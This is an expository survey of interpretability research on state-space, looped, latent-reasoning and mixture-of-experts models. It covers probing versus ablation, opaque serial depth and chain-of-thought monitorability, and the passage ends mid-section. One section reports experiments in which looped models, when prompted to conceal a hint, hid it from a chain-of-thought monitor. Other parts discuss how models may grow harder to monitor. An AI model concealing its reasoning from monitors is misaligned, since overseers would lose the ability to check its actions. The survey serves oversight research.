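A probe can read a property at a site where the model doesn't use it, though researchers often assume otherwise. When Wang and Reid deleted the most readable directions from Mamba-2's state, the model still got all 37 answers right. The obvious way to test whether the model uses a property at a site can also fail.

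The parity task shows both problems. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and at each position the model must output whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are odd, odd, even, odd. The model only has to store one bit, which each 1 flips and each 0 leaves unchanged.

Suppose a layer's output has two coordinates, both equal to 1 when the count is odd and −1 when it is even. If later layers use only the first coordinate, a probe can still read parity from the second with 100% accuracy, even though deleting the second does not change the model's output.

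Now suppose later layers add the two coordinates and check the sign of the sum. The model uses both, but deleting one only changes the sum from 2 to 1, or from −2 to −1, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who found parity in the first coordinate, deleted that coordinate and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Deleting the diagonal direction (1, 1) would remove both copies, but a probe may not find that direction, because either coordinate alone is enough to read parity.

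### Deleting one direction

*Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (Jiang, 2026) compared probes with deletions on three tasks: parity, tracking how a series of shuffles rearranges three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested, up to ten levels. Jiang trained four-layer transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2 models, and two older kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang also fine-tuned Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M, with four training runs for each model and task.

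A linear probe reads a property along some direction w, a vector of length 1. To delete that direction from the residual stream vector h, Jiang computed

h′ = h − (h · w) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4).

In the last layer of Mamba-130M, probes predict parity with 97.9% accuracy and bracket depth with 99.0%. Deleting the probe's direction in that layer removed only 0.02% of the model's above-chance accuracy on parity and 0.67% on brackets.

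Activation patching at almost the same site had a large effect. Jiang paired inputs that had different answers and copied the vector at the tested position from one run into the other, just after the second-to-last layer. If ℓ is the logit of the answer that was correct in the source run, the share of the effect that the copy recovers is

r = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_original) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_original)

For example, if that logit is 5 in the source run, −3 in the other run and 4.8 after the copy, then r = 7.8 / 8 = 0.975. On average, r was 97.5% on parity and 98.4% on brackets.

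Deleting one direction hadn't removed the information, which explains why these results seem to conflict. When Jiang fitted a new probe after the deletion, it decoded parity from Mamba as well as before (0.988, compared with 0.987). The latest version of the paper, retitled *Refit the Probe*, therefore no longer treats a harmless deletion as evidence that the model doesn't need the information.

The patching result is also limited evidence of where the computation happens. Only one layer came after the patch, so the copied vector had already passed through nearly the whole model. The vector nearly determines the model's answer, but any earlier layer could have computed its contents, as with layer 39 in the name circuit.

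### Deleting everything a probe can find

For a more thorough test, Jiang fitted a probe, deleted its direction, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until probes did no better than chance or the deletions reached a limit, which was 256 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions in the fine-tuned models. Deleting that many directions could damage a model regardless of what they contained, so Jiang compared the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

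On parity, Mamba-130M lost 89% of its above-chance accuracy, while deleting random directions reduced it by only 1.3%. Pythia-160M lost 71%, compared with 2.4% for random directions. Both models therefore relied on information that had seemed unnecessary when Jiang deleted one direction. Even this deletion was incomplete, because a new probe on Mamba still reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

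The bracket results are harder to interpret. Pythia lost 92% of its above-chance accuracy, but deleting random directions also reduced it by 42%. For Mamba the figures were 71% and 10%.

One of the four small Mamba models trained on parity is an exception. After 23 deletions, a new probe on its last layer scored 51.4%, close to guessing, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The model may still have encoded parity in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Jiang doesn't attribute this to Mamba's architecture, because results varied widely between training runs of other models too.

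### The most readable layer

Researchers often intervene at the layer where a probe performs best. Jiang tested this choice on the bracket task by deleting the probe's direction from each layer in turn. The table numbers layers from 0 and shows the share of above-chance accuracy lost after each deletion.

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss from deletion there | Layer where deletion hurt most | Loss from deletion there |
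|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |

The largest losses varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, so their exact sizes mean little. The losses also measure only how sensitive each layer is to having one direction removed. Still, in all three models, the layer where the information was easiest to read was a poor guide to where an edit would have the most effect.

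The first version of the paper missed Mamba's fragile layer because the probe and the deletion acted on different vectors. This mistake is easy to make when comparing architectures, because the standard software for Mamba records the residual stream after each layer, while the software for Pythia's architecture records it before each layer. "Layer 10" therefore refers to different points in the two models.

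Differences in training can also look like differences between architectures. In an early comparison of two 1.4-billion-parameter models, a probe could read the type of the innermost open bracket from Mamba (0.81) but hardly from Pythia. However, the models had not learned their task equally well, and when Jiang compared them at similar task accuracy, the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.87 on both.

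Jiang's results are also further evidence that Mamba relies on its convolution more for some tasks than for others. Jiang trained small Mamba models without the convolution and tested them on strings of 120 tokens, three times the training length. Leaving out the convolution lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on parity and 12.6 points on shuffles, but made no significant difference on brackets.

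### The state sink in Mamba-2

Probes can also mislead researchers looking for the heads responsible for a behaviour. Transformer heads often put weight on a text's first token, and researchers call this an attention sink. Mamba has a rough counterpart, the state sink. In some of its units the step size, which controls both writing and forgetting, is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as line breaks or the marker that opens a text.

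Jiang (2026), in *Detection vs. Execution*, used this signal to select heads in Mamba-2. For each head, Jiang averaged the value from which the model computes the step size, separately for four classes of token (opening markers, line breaks, punctuation and ordinary words). Jiang then subtracted the head's average on a reference set of other tokens from each class average. A head counted as an opening specialist if the difference exceeded 0.5 for opening markers and for no other class. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 254 of 5,120 heads (5%) qualified.

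Jiang then silenced these heads and asked the model to find one item in a text of 1,024 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the average loss on the answer's tokens was below 3.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 5% per token. The unmodified model succeeded in all 30 trials, and the model without these heads succeeded in none. Silencing them raised the average loss from 0.03 to 9.70, which means the model gave the answer's tokens almost no probability.

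Silencing a random set of the same size left all 30 trials successful. So did silencing the same number of other heads in the same layers, chosen for their large step-size values. The effect therefore wasn't simply due to removing 5% of the heads or the most active ones. In Mamba-1, which computes a step size for each channel, silencing the specialists had a similar effect, but silencing other highly active channels also reduced retrieval to zero, so the specialist label is much less informative there.

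### A circuit, but not the only one

Jiang tested whether the 254 heads are the circuit for handling the start of a text. He compared them with a second set of the same size, made up of the most strongly activated heads. The two sets shared only 13 heads. In a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, the corresponding sets shared 11.

The table shows how much silencing each set raised the model's loss, compared with silencing random sets of the same size. For each model, one column covers the first eight tokens of a text and the other covers predictions of line breaks. Loss is measured in nats, and an increase of 1 nat means the correct token's probability falls to about 37% of its former value.

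| Heads silenced | 1.3B, text openings | 1.3B, line breaks | 2.7B, text openings | 2.7B, line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most activated heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Heads in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists outside the other set | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most activated heads that are not specialists | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

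The second set mattered at least as much as the first in every column. The shared heads explain part of this, but in each column at least one set with no shared heads still had a clear effect. The latest version of the paper is called *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* because the specialists are important, but another selection rule finds a mostly different set that is important too. These comparisons measured prediction loss, so they don't show whether the second set is also essential for retrieval.

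In the smaller model, the specialists' whole effect seems to come from the 11 shared heads. Silencing the other 240 specialists did less harm than silencing random heads, so the specialist label did not indicate importance for most of the heads that had it.

The specialist heads were selected by how much their step size varies with the token, but that variation accounts for little of their importance. When Jiang removed it, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the same heads' output raised the loss by between 1.5 and 7.3 nats.

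The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that a larger group of heads, those that responded to exactly two classes of token, detects boundaries while the specialists act on them. Jiang's evidence was that the larger group's responses to opening markers and line breaks had a cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the specialists. Later controls undermined the argument, because random heads from the same layers reached 0.86 and heads that responded to three or more classes reached 0.91.

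### Scaling a bottleneck in Mamba

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* tries to improve a model by editing a site chosen from measurements. The researchers broke down the parameters of Mamba-130M into sparsely used components and measured how each layer used them. Layer 20 of 24 stood out, and they traced much of this to the learned constants that the model adds when it computes the step size. They call the layer a bottleneck that forces varied information through a few channels. The study's slides report similar bottlenecks at 83% to 90% of the depth of five Mamba models.

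The edit scaled the layer's activations and left those constants unchanged. The researchers tested 668 of the layer's 768 activation subspaces (in effect, the entries of its activation vector) by setting each one to zero. For 435 of them, this lowered next-token accuracy by more than 2%, and the researchers multiplied those by five. They multiplied another 155, whose removal made little difference, by two. They chose the sites and settings separately for each model, and the average gain across seven models and six benchmarks was 8.27%.

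The gain alone doesn't show that layer 20 was restricting information, and some of the study's other results are hard to reconcile with that account. Deleting the step-sensitive activations raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, and deleting the layer's activations raised it to 77.0%. The researchers argue that the layer concentrates information so heavily that either amplifying or removing it can help. That may be true, but it is difficult to test because it fits improvements from both a fivefold increase and complete removal.

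The control experiment is also inconclusive. On an instruction-following benchmark, scaling activations in layer 20 gave 72.5%, the same score as the unmodified model, while scaling them in neighbouring layers gave 59% to 69%. This suggests that the edit does less harm in layer 20 than in other layers, but it didn't improve the score.

The researchers also built a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, and trained it from scratch. At 130 million parameters, it averaged 81.7% on a long-context benchmark, compared with 72.6% for the original. But they made seven changes at once, including states that decay at three different rates and a sparse form of attention, and didn't test each one separately because of the compute required. Attention could improve long-context performance whether or not the original model had a bottleneck, so the gain doesn't confirm their diagnosis.

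### Which problems come from recurrence?

Many of these problems also arise in transformers. When Jiang deleted the most readable direction in Pythia-160M, the model lost only 3.6% of its above-chance accuracy on parity. On the bracket task, its most readable layer wasn't its most fragile. Jiang also cites earlier work on transformers in which tracing a fact to a layer did not reveal the best layer for editing it. The remedies, such as fitting a new probe after a deletion and comparing the result with random deletions, apply to any architecture, including models that reason in vectors.

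In a recurrent model, information can also sit in the state or move to a later token through the convolution, so there are more places to check. Jiang's parity experiments read and edited the residual stream, so they don't show what the recurrent states held. Patching one position also leaves in place the states that the model built from the unpatched input, although a transformer's attention cache creates a similar problem.

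The state sink problem may come from parameter sharing. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head use the same step size, even though they may do different work. In a Mamba-1 model of similar size, where each channel has its own step size, 29% of channels were opening specialists, compared with 5% of heads in Mamba-2. In Pythia, few heads responded to exactly two classes of token, and silencing them had almost no effect.

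To check whether larger units alone explain the difference, Jiang combined Mamba-1's channels into random groups of up to 64, and the share of specialists stayed at about 29%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging 64 random channels gives nearly the same result for every group in a layer, whereas Mamba-2's heads can differ. The models also differ in state size and training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

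Jiang predicts the same problem wherever a model controls its memory in larger units than it computes with. Gated DeltaNet would be a good test, since each of its heads uses one α and one β for its whole state, but Jiang's state sink experiments covered neither it nor any hybrid model. The check is easy to run and involves choosing heads by two rules, then silencing the heads that only one rule selected.

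## What becomes hard to read when a model loops its layers or reasons in vectors?

A standard transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive computation steps before it has to output a token, because it produces each token in one pass through its layers. Only the chosen token goes back to the first layer. Later tokens can use vectors from earlier ones through attention, but layer 30's output at one token can affect only layers 31 and above at later tokens this way. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to go through the chain of thought, where people can read it.

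Models described as "recurrent" differ in whether information can return to an earlier layer. Mamba carries a state from one token to the next inside each layer, so information moves along the text and up through the layers but never back to an earlier layer. A looped model sends the residual stream back to an earlier layer several times before it produces a token. A latent reasoning model feeds the last layer's vector back to the first layer in place of a token, and can repeat this for as many steps as its developers allow.

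### Measuring the computation between readable steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through a readable step. Counting layers would be simpler, but "layer" has no fixed meaning, so these Google DeepMind researchers borrowed the idea of circuit depth from complexity theory. They treat the network as a circuit of small operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a network f is then

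Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path through C)

where C can be any circuit that computes f and isn't unreasonably large. Without a limit on size, an enormous table listing the answer to every possible input could stand in for any amount of reasoning.

Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

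Opaque depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit from one point treated as readable to the next. The readable points are usually the input and output tokens, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens has the same opaque depth as the single run of the model that produces its last token.

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published depths are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Longer text raises the bound only slightly. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds 8.

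Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows in other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the activation vectors, and K is the number of latent reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like |
|---|---|
| Transformer, dense or with experts | L (log T + log D) |
| Model with recurrent layers | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | K L (log T + log D) |
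| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

They suggest that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense ones. This is plausible, because experts run in parallel, so developers can add parameters without adding layers. Their automatic calculator, which overestimates the hand-derived bounds by about 28%, gave a depth of 4,096 for an expert model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experts. The calculator gave 5,728 for the dense Gemma 3 1B, even though it has 26 layers and the expert model has 28. Part of the gap may therefore come from something other than experts or the number of layers, such as Gemma's additional normalisation steps. The expert model's figure is also for a text of only 512 tokens, but by the hand-derived formula this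 explains only about 130 of the difference. A fairer test would replace the feed-forward layers with experts in an otherwise identical model.

### Why Mamba's state adds little depth

According to the table, the depth of a model with recurrent layers grows in proportion to the length of the text. This is right for older designs such as the LSTM, which must finish computing one state before starting the next. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that it greatly overstates the depth of Mamba. Mamba's update is linear, and a circuit can merge linear updates in pairs instead of computing them one after another.

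Take the one-number state from earlier, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and the inputs 1, 0, 2, 4. Computing one update at a time gives the states 1, 0.5, 2.25 and 5.125. But the first two updates together turn any state s into

0.5 (0.5 s + 1) + 0 = 0.25 s + 0.5

and the last two together turn it into

0.5 (0.5 s + 2) + 4 = 0.25 s + 5

A circuit can compute both at the same time. Feeding the first result into the second gives 0.0625 s + 5.125, which is 5.125 when the state starts at zero. Four updates took two rounds of merging, and 100,000 updates would take 17. In a model with 60 Mamba layers, the updates would add roughly 60 × 17 = 1,020 rounds to the longest path, instead of about 100,000.

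The shortcut works because each layer computes its A and B from the current token's vector, not from the state. If the layer applied a nonlinear function to the state at every step, the updates wouldn't merge. Software usually runs Mamba one token at a time when it generates text, but this doesn't change the depth, which depends only on the shallowest circuit for the same function.

Gated DeltaNet layers allow the same merging, but their A is a matrix, so merging two updates means multiplying two matrices. With 128 by 128 matrices, as in Qwen3.5-4B, each round takes about eight levels of gates instead of one or two. Redwood Research calls the resulting increase in depth moderate. It reports that Kimi K3, which uses a related layer, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and finds this somewhat concerning, though less so than if the same depth came from stacked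 layers.

Mamba's state can therefore be hard to read even if it doesn't give the model much more room to reason between tokens. Wang and Reid's lens and Young's dictionaries address the difficulty of reading stored information. Loops and latent steps raise the separate problem of long computations that never appear as text.

### How loops and latent steps add up

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give a simple formula for the number of layers that a looped model runs in sequence:

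L_eff = L_fixed + R × L_loop

Here L_fixed is the number of layers that run once, L_loop is the number inside the loop, and R is the number of passes. If a model has 60 layers and runs 40 of them four times, L_eff = 20 + 4 × 40 = 180. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B, an open model, loops all of its 48 layers four times, so its L_eff is 192.

Redwood Research offers a rule of thumb for converting layers into circuit depth. Each layer of a standard transformer contributes about

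4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17

with the logarithms rounded up. For vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, that is 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 per layer. The table applies it to three versions of a 60-layer model.

| Version | Layers in sequence between readable steps | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 60 | 4,920 |
| 40 of the 60 layers run four times | 180 | 14,760 |
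| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 60,000 | 4,920,000 |

Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. The looped version would fall within that range, but the latent reasoning version would have a depth almost 300 times that figure.

Tripling the depth is still a big change compared with how fast depth usually grows. Redwood Research estimates, from trends in model size and training compute, that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year. At that rate, going from 60 layers to 180 would take about five and a half years. Looping doesn't have to make a model deeper, though, since a developer could replace 120 separate layers with 60 that run twice.

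These figures are comparable only when they come from the same method. Redwood Research allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so each step can include more computation. Its bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same model.

### What counts as a readable step

Everything depends on which points in the circuit count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever does the calculation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the formal version of Redwood's proposal, set out conditions that a developer can check before training:

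- The model learned in pretraining to produce material that people understand, such as text or code, at that point.
- Virtually every symbol it can output there got its meaning from that pretraining, or has a meaning that people assigned to it individually.
- Nobody has since changed the model so that it treats those symbols as a different kind of data.

The conditions exclude Coconut, the best-known latent reasoning method, because it passes on whole vectors. They also exclude methods that give a model new symbols with no connection to human language, or that feed in a blend of several tokens' vectors. A method that writes ordinary text alongside the vectors is still excluded, because the longest path can go through the vectors instead of the text. The same applies to agents that exchange vectors with one another or store them to read later.

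Sheffield and colleagues also stress how training shapes these steps. Picking a token interrupts the gradient, so training can't make small adjustments to the token to suit the layers that read it next. The gradient does pass through Coconut's vectors, so training can adjust them in whatever direction makes the next step more accurate, and nothing in that process keeps them close to human language.

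Under these conditions, the tokens in a chain of thought count as readable even if reinforcement learning makes them garbled, because otherwise nobody could calculate the depth in advance. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can follow the text.

The measure can also be too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200, which makes up most of the model's score. But the procedure takes in only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly do any hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition.

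A more basic limit is that opaque depth describes only what an architecture permits. The safety argument is that some harmful tasks, such as developing a plan and repeatedly revising it, seem to need many steps in a row. A model with little opaque depth would have to write those steps down, while a model with more could leave them out. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a model does leave them out and, if so, whether the missing steps can be recovered.

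### Can researchers decode reasoning in vectors?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined Coconut and a similar method, CODI. Both feed the final layer's vector back in as the next input, but CODI first passes it through a small extra network. The researchers applied each method to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent steps per question.

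They first checked whether the models needed those steps by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Comparable models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning. The result was surprising because earlier researchers had credited Coconut's success on these puzzles to a search that follows many paths at once inside the vectors.

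Training was the likelier explanation. The latent models had learned from worked solutions, which the models that answer immediately had never seen. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used the same data to train models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning. Coconut then did equally well on the puzzles with and without its latent steps, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. A search decoded from the vectors on these puzzles would therefore be something the model didn't need. Jiang's parity experiments showed the same problem with probing.

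On arithmetic word problems, the models did need at least some of their latent steps. The researchers applied the model's final output step to each latent vector, as in the logit lens, and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. One problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut with GPT-2 Small, 3 and 10 ranked near the top for one vector, and 30 ranked first for the next. Later, 5 and 8 ranked near the top for one vector, and 40 ranked first for the next. The last vector gave 70, the right answer.

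To check this at scale, a search program worked backwards from each answer and looked for every number in a known solution, in a possible order. The table shows how often it found a complete solution among problems the models answered correctly.

| Model | Numbers must all appear in the vectors | Numbers from the question also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut with GPT-2 Small | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models | 8% to 17% | 65% to 71% |

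The study's headline range of 65% to 93% comes from the more lenient test. The three models that scored low on the stricter test mostly stored intermediate results, such as 30 and 40, rather than the numbers used to calculate them. The lenient test is still informative, because the lists weren't so long that they would contain any solution by chance. When the program looked for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps, it found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. On problems that the models got wrong, it found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time.

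The search requires a known solution, which a monitor wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method is to guess the step behind each vector and then change one of that step's numbers in the question. If a vector stands for 3 × 10 = 30, changing three crosswords to four should change the vector's top number to 40. They made three changes for each step. In Coconut with GPT-2 Small, they could confirm a full line of reasoning for 67% of correct answers when all three changes had to work, and for 93% when one was enough. With Llama, Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower. These tests show that a vector changes with the result of a step, but not that the final answer depends on that vector.

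The models were probably readable because their training relied on written reasoning. Coconut's training starts from written solutions and gradually replaces the steps with vectors, while CODI learns to match a model that reasons in text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the result may not extend to models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from human language. On arithmetic, reasoning in vectors was more accurate than answering immediately but had no clear advantage over written reasoning. Llama solved 59.4% of the problems with written reasoning, 56.0% with CODI, 35.7% with Coconut and 30.1% when it answered immediately. A method that made better use of its vectors, over hundreds of steps instead of six, could be much harder to decode.

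Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared how well a monitor can detect that a model relied on a hint when its reasoning is written and when it is latent. For latent reasoning, the monitor used probes or translated the vectors back into text. On mathematics and question answering, the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals affected detection more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. This result is more encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models, than for outside auditors who see only what a model writes.

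### Do looped models write down less?

A looped model still writes an ordinary chain of thought, but it may do more of its reasoning between tokens and write less of it down. Loops also make that reasoning harder to inspect, because the 40 looped layers in the 60-layer example each run four times with the same weights. An analyst can patch the residual stream after only the third pass, but disabling a neuron by changing its weights affects all four passes.

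Wang and colleagues tested how looping affects a model's written reasoning, partly because of speculation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops its layers. They used two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which let a user choose the number of passes. They compared the default of four passes with six and eight. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. A separate language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether the Ouro model had acknowledged relying on that guess.

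The score adjusts for questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it. Then at least half of its correct answers with the hint depend on the hint, so a good monitor should flag at least 50% of them. If the monitor flags 30% of them, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. The maximum score is 100%.

Clear declines appeared on three tasks, and only when the prompt told the model to conceal the hint. The table shows the smaller model's results under the most direct version of that instruction.

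| Task | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the monitor that read the chain of thought did about as well at every depth. The models' mistakes on the questions don't seem to explain the declines, because their accuracy mostly held steady with more passes, and changes in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in the score. In some examples, the deeper model presented the hint as a separate check on its answer or left it out.

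Changing the number of passes within one model is a good design, since the weights and training data stay the same. The evidence is still thin. The logic task has only 50 questions, and the researchers kept only those where the hint helped at every depth. They ran each question four times. Eight passes is also twice the default, so the models may behave differently at that depth from one designed to run that deep. Because the prompts asked for concealment, the result may mean that additional passes help a model follow that instruction. It isn't evidence that looped models leave out their reasoning unprompted.

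Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable. They consider this comparison noisier because the models differ in training data and methods. Open looped models are small and few of them reason well, so a larger one could still be less monitorable.

### Text diffusion models

Text diffusion models start with masked or noisy text and revise many positions at once over a series of steps, rather than writing from left to right. In models such as LLaDA and Dream, only tokens pass from one step to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assign these models the depth of a single step, if the intermediate tokens count as readable.

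The readable intermediate steps of a diffusion model may reveal less about its reasoning than an ordinary chain of thought does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable step is only a snapshot of a computation. An ordinary chain of thought often also explains the computation, because it resembles the way people write out their reasoning. A diffusion model could lose that property without any increase in depth. Redwood Research likewise expects the intermediate text to look garbled, with the reasoning spread across the whole passage.

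Other diffusion models, including Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, also pass vectors between steps, so their depth grows with every step. According to Redwood Research, Google DeepMind researchers have argued that they can often work out what those vectors encode. Redwood welcomes this work but doubts that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and predicts that it will become less effective as models grow.

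### Reasoning without text in any architecture

A model can come to rely less on its chain of thought even if its depth stays the same. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines monitorability indirectly, through how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, but so did lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that it predicted ordinary text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

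*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, gathers further evidence that models with better perplexity are consistently more able to work without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening.

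Better prediction is the main aim of pretraining, so developers can't avoid this trend just by keeping the dense transformer. Opaque serial depth wouldn't measure the trend, because two models with the same 60-layer architecture have the same limit on consecutive steps, even though the better-trained one may get much more done within it.

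## Can models be built to be interpretable, and what does it cost?

Better training seems to make models harder to monitor whatever their architecture, but developers can still choose designs whose parts are easier to interpret. Most attempts redesign the feed-forward layer, usually by dividing it into experts. Others give the recurrent state a fixed meaning or remove most of the model's weights. Each design should make some part of the model easier to interpret, but most lose some quality or need more computing power.

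### MoE-X: experts as one wide, sparse layer

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on records of chess games to find out which layers have the most readable neurons. Chess is convenient because the researchers know the true board position at every move. They tested each neuron in one layer as a classifier for facts about the board, kept the best F1 for each fact, and averaged these to get the coverage score.

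Wider layers scored higher. A layer with 16 neurons per residual stream dimension scored 0.53, while a layer with four per dimension, plus a sparse autoencoder that made the total parameter count similar, scored 0.45. Activating fewer neurons at once usually helped too, though the sparsest settings weren't always the best.

A mixture-of-experts layer is already wide and sparse. To see this, put all the experts' neurons side by side and multiply each activation by the router's weight for its expert:

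z = (g₁z₁, g₂z₂, …, g_M z_M)

y = W z

Here zⱼ holds the neuron activations of expert j, and W joins the experts' output matrices. For example, suppose a layer has four experts with two neurons each. If the router picks experts 2 and 4 with weights 0.625 and 0.375, and their neurons have activations (1, 0) and (0, 2), then z = (0, 0, 0.625, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.75). The output is exactly the same as the original expert layer's.

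Yang and colleagues' proposed design, MoE-X, makes z even sparser. Its experts use ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. In the chess model, this left only about 166 neurons active per token, compared with about 4,091 with the more common GELU function.

The router also prefers experts that will have few active neurons. Counting them would mean running every expert, so the router treats each expert's input weights as draws from a bell curve and estimates

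active neurons ≈ D Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their inputs for this token, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With D = 2,048, a ratio of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −2 about 47, so the router prefers the second expert.

The table compares chess models with the same number of active parameters. The reconstruction score measures how well the board can be rebuilt from the neurons. Switch is a standard mixture-of-experts design, and Monet is another design meant to be interpretable.

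| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |

Ordinary experts account for nearly all of the gain in coverage. This fits the finding by Herbst and colleagues that single neurons in ordinary experts are often enough to identify a concept. It has a similar weakness, because the best score is taken from 16,384 neurons in the expert models and only 4,096 in the dense model. The reconstruction gain over Switch comes mostly from ReLU, which alone raised the score to 0.829, while the new router alone reached only 0.740. ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so sparsity isn't sufficient by itself.

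The small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42 on a standard dataset of web text, compared with 22.83 for GPT-2 Small (lower is better). However, MoE-X used 180 million active parameters, while GPT-2 Small used 124 million. A Switch model the same size as MoE-X is a fairer baseline, and it did better than MoE-X, with a perplexity of 18.36. At the next size up, MoE-X did better than Switch (14.78 against 15.43).

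To measure how interpretable the neurons were on text, the researchers had a language model describe 1,000 random neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, and the medium one did better. Running GPT-2 on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations raised its perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60. MoE-X avoids this increase because the analyst reads the model's own neurons directly.

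### Monet: a quarter of a million experts per layer

If broad experts mix unrelated topics, one remedy is to use many more, narrower experts. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) describe a model with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many experts separately takes a lot of memory. They calculate that a million experts of one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with vectors of length 2,048.

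Monet instead stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and builds an expert from any pair:

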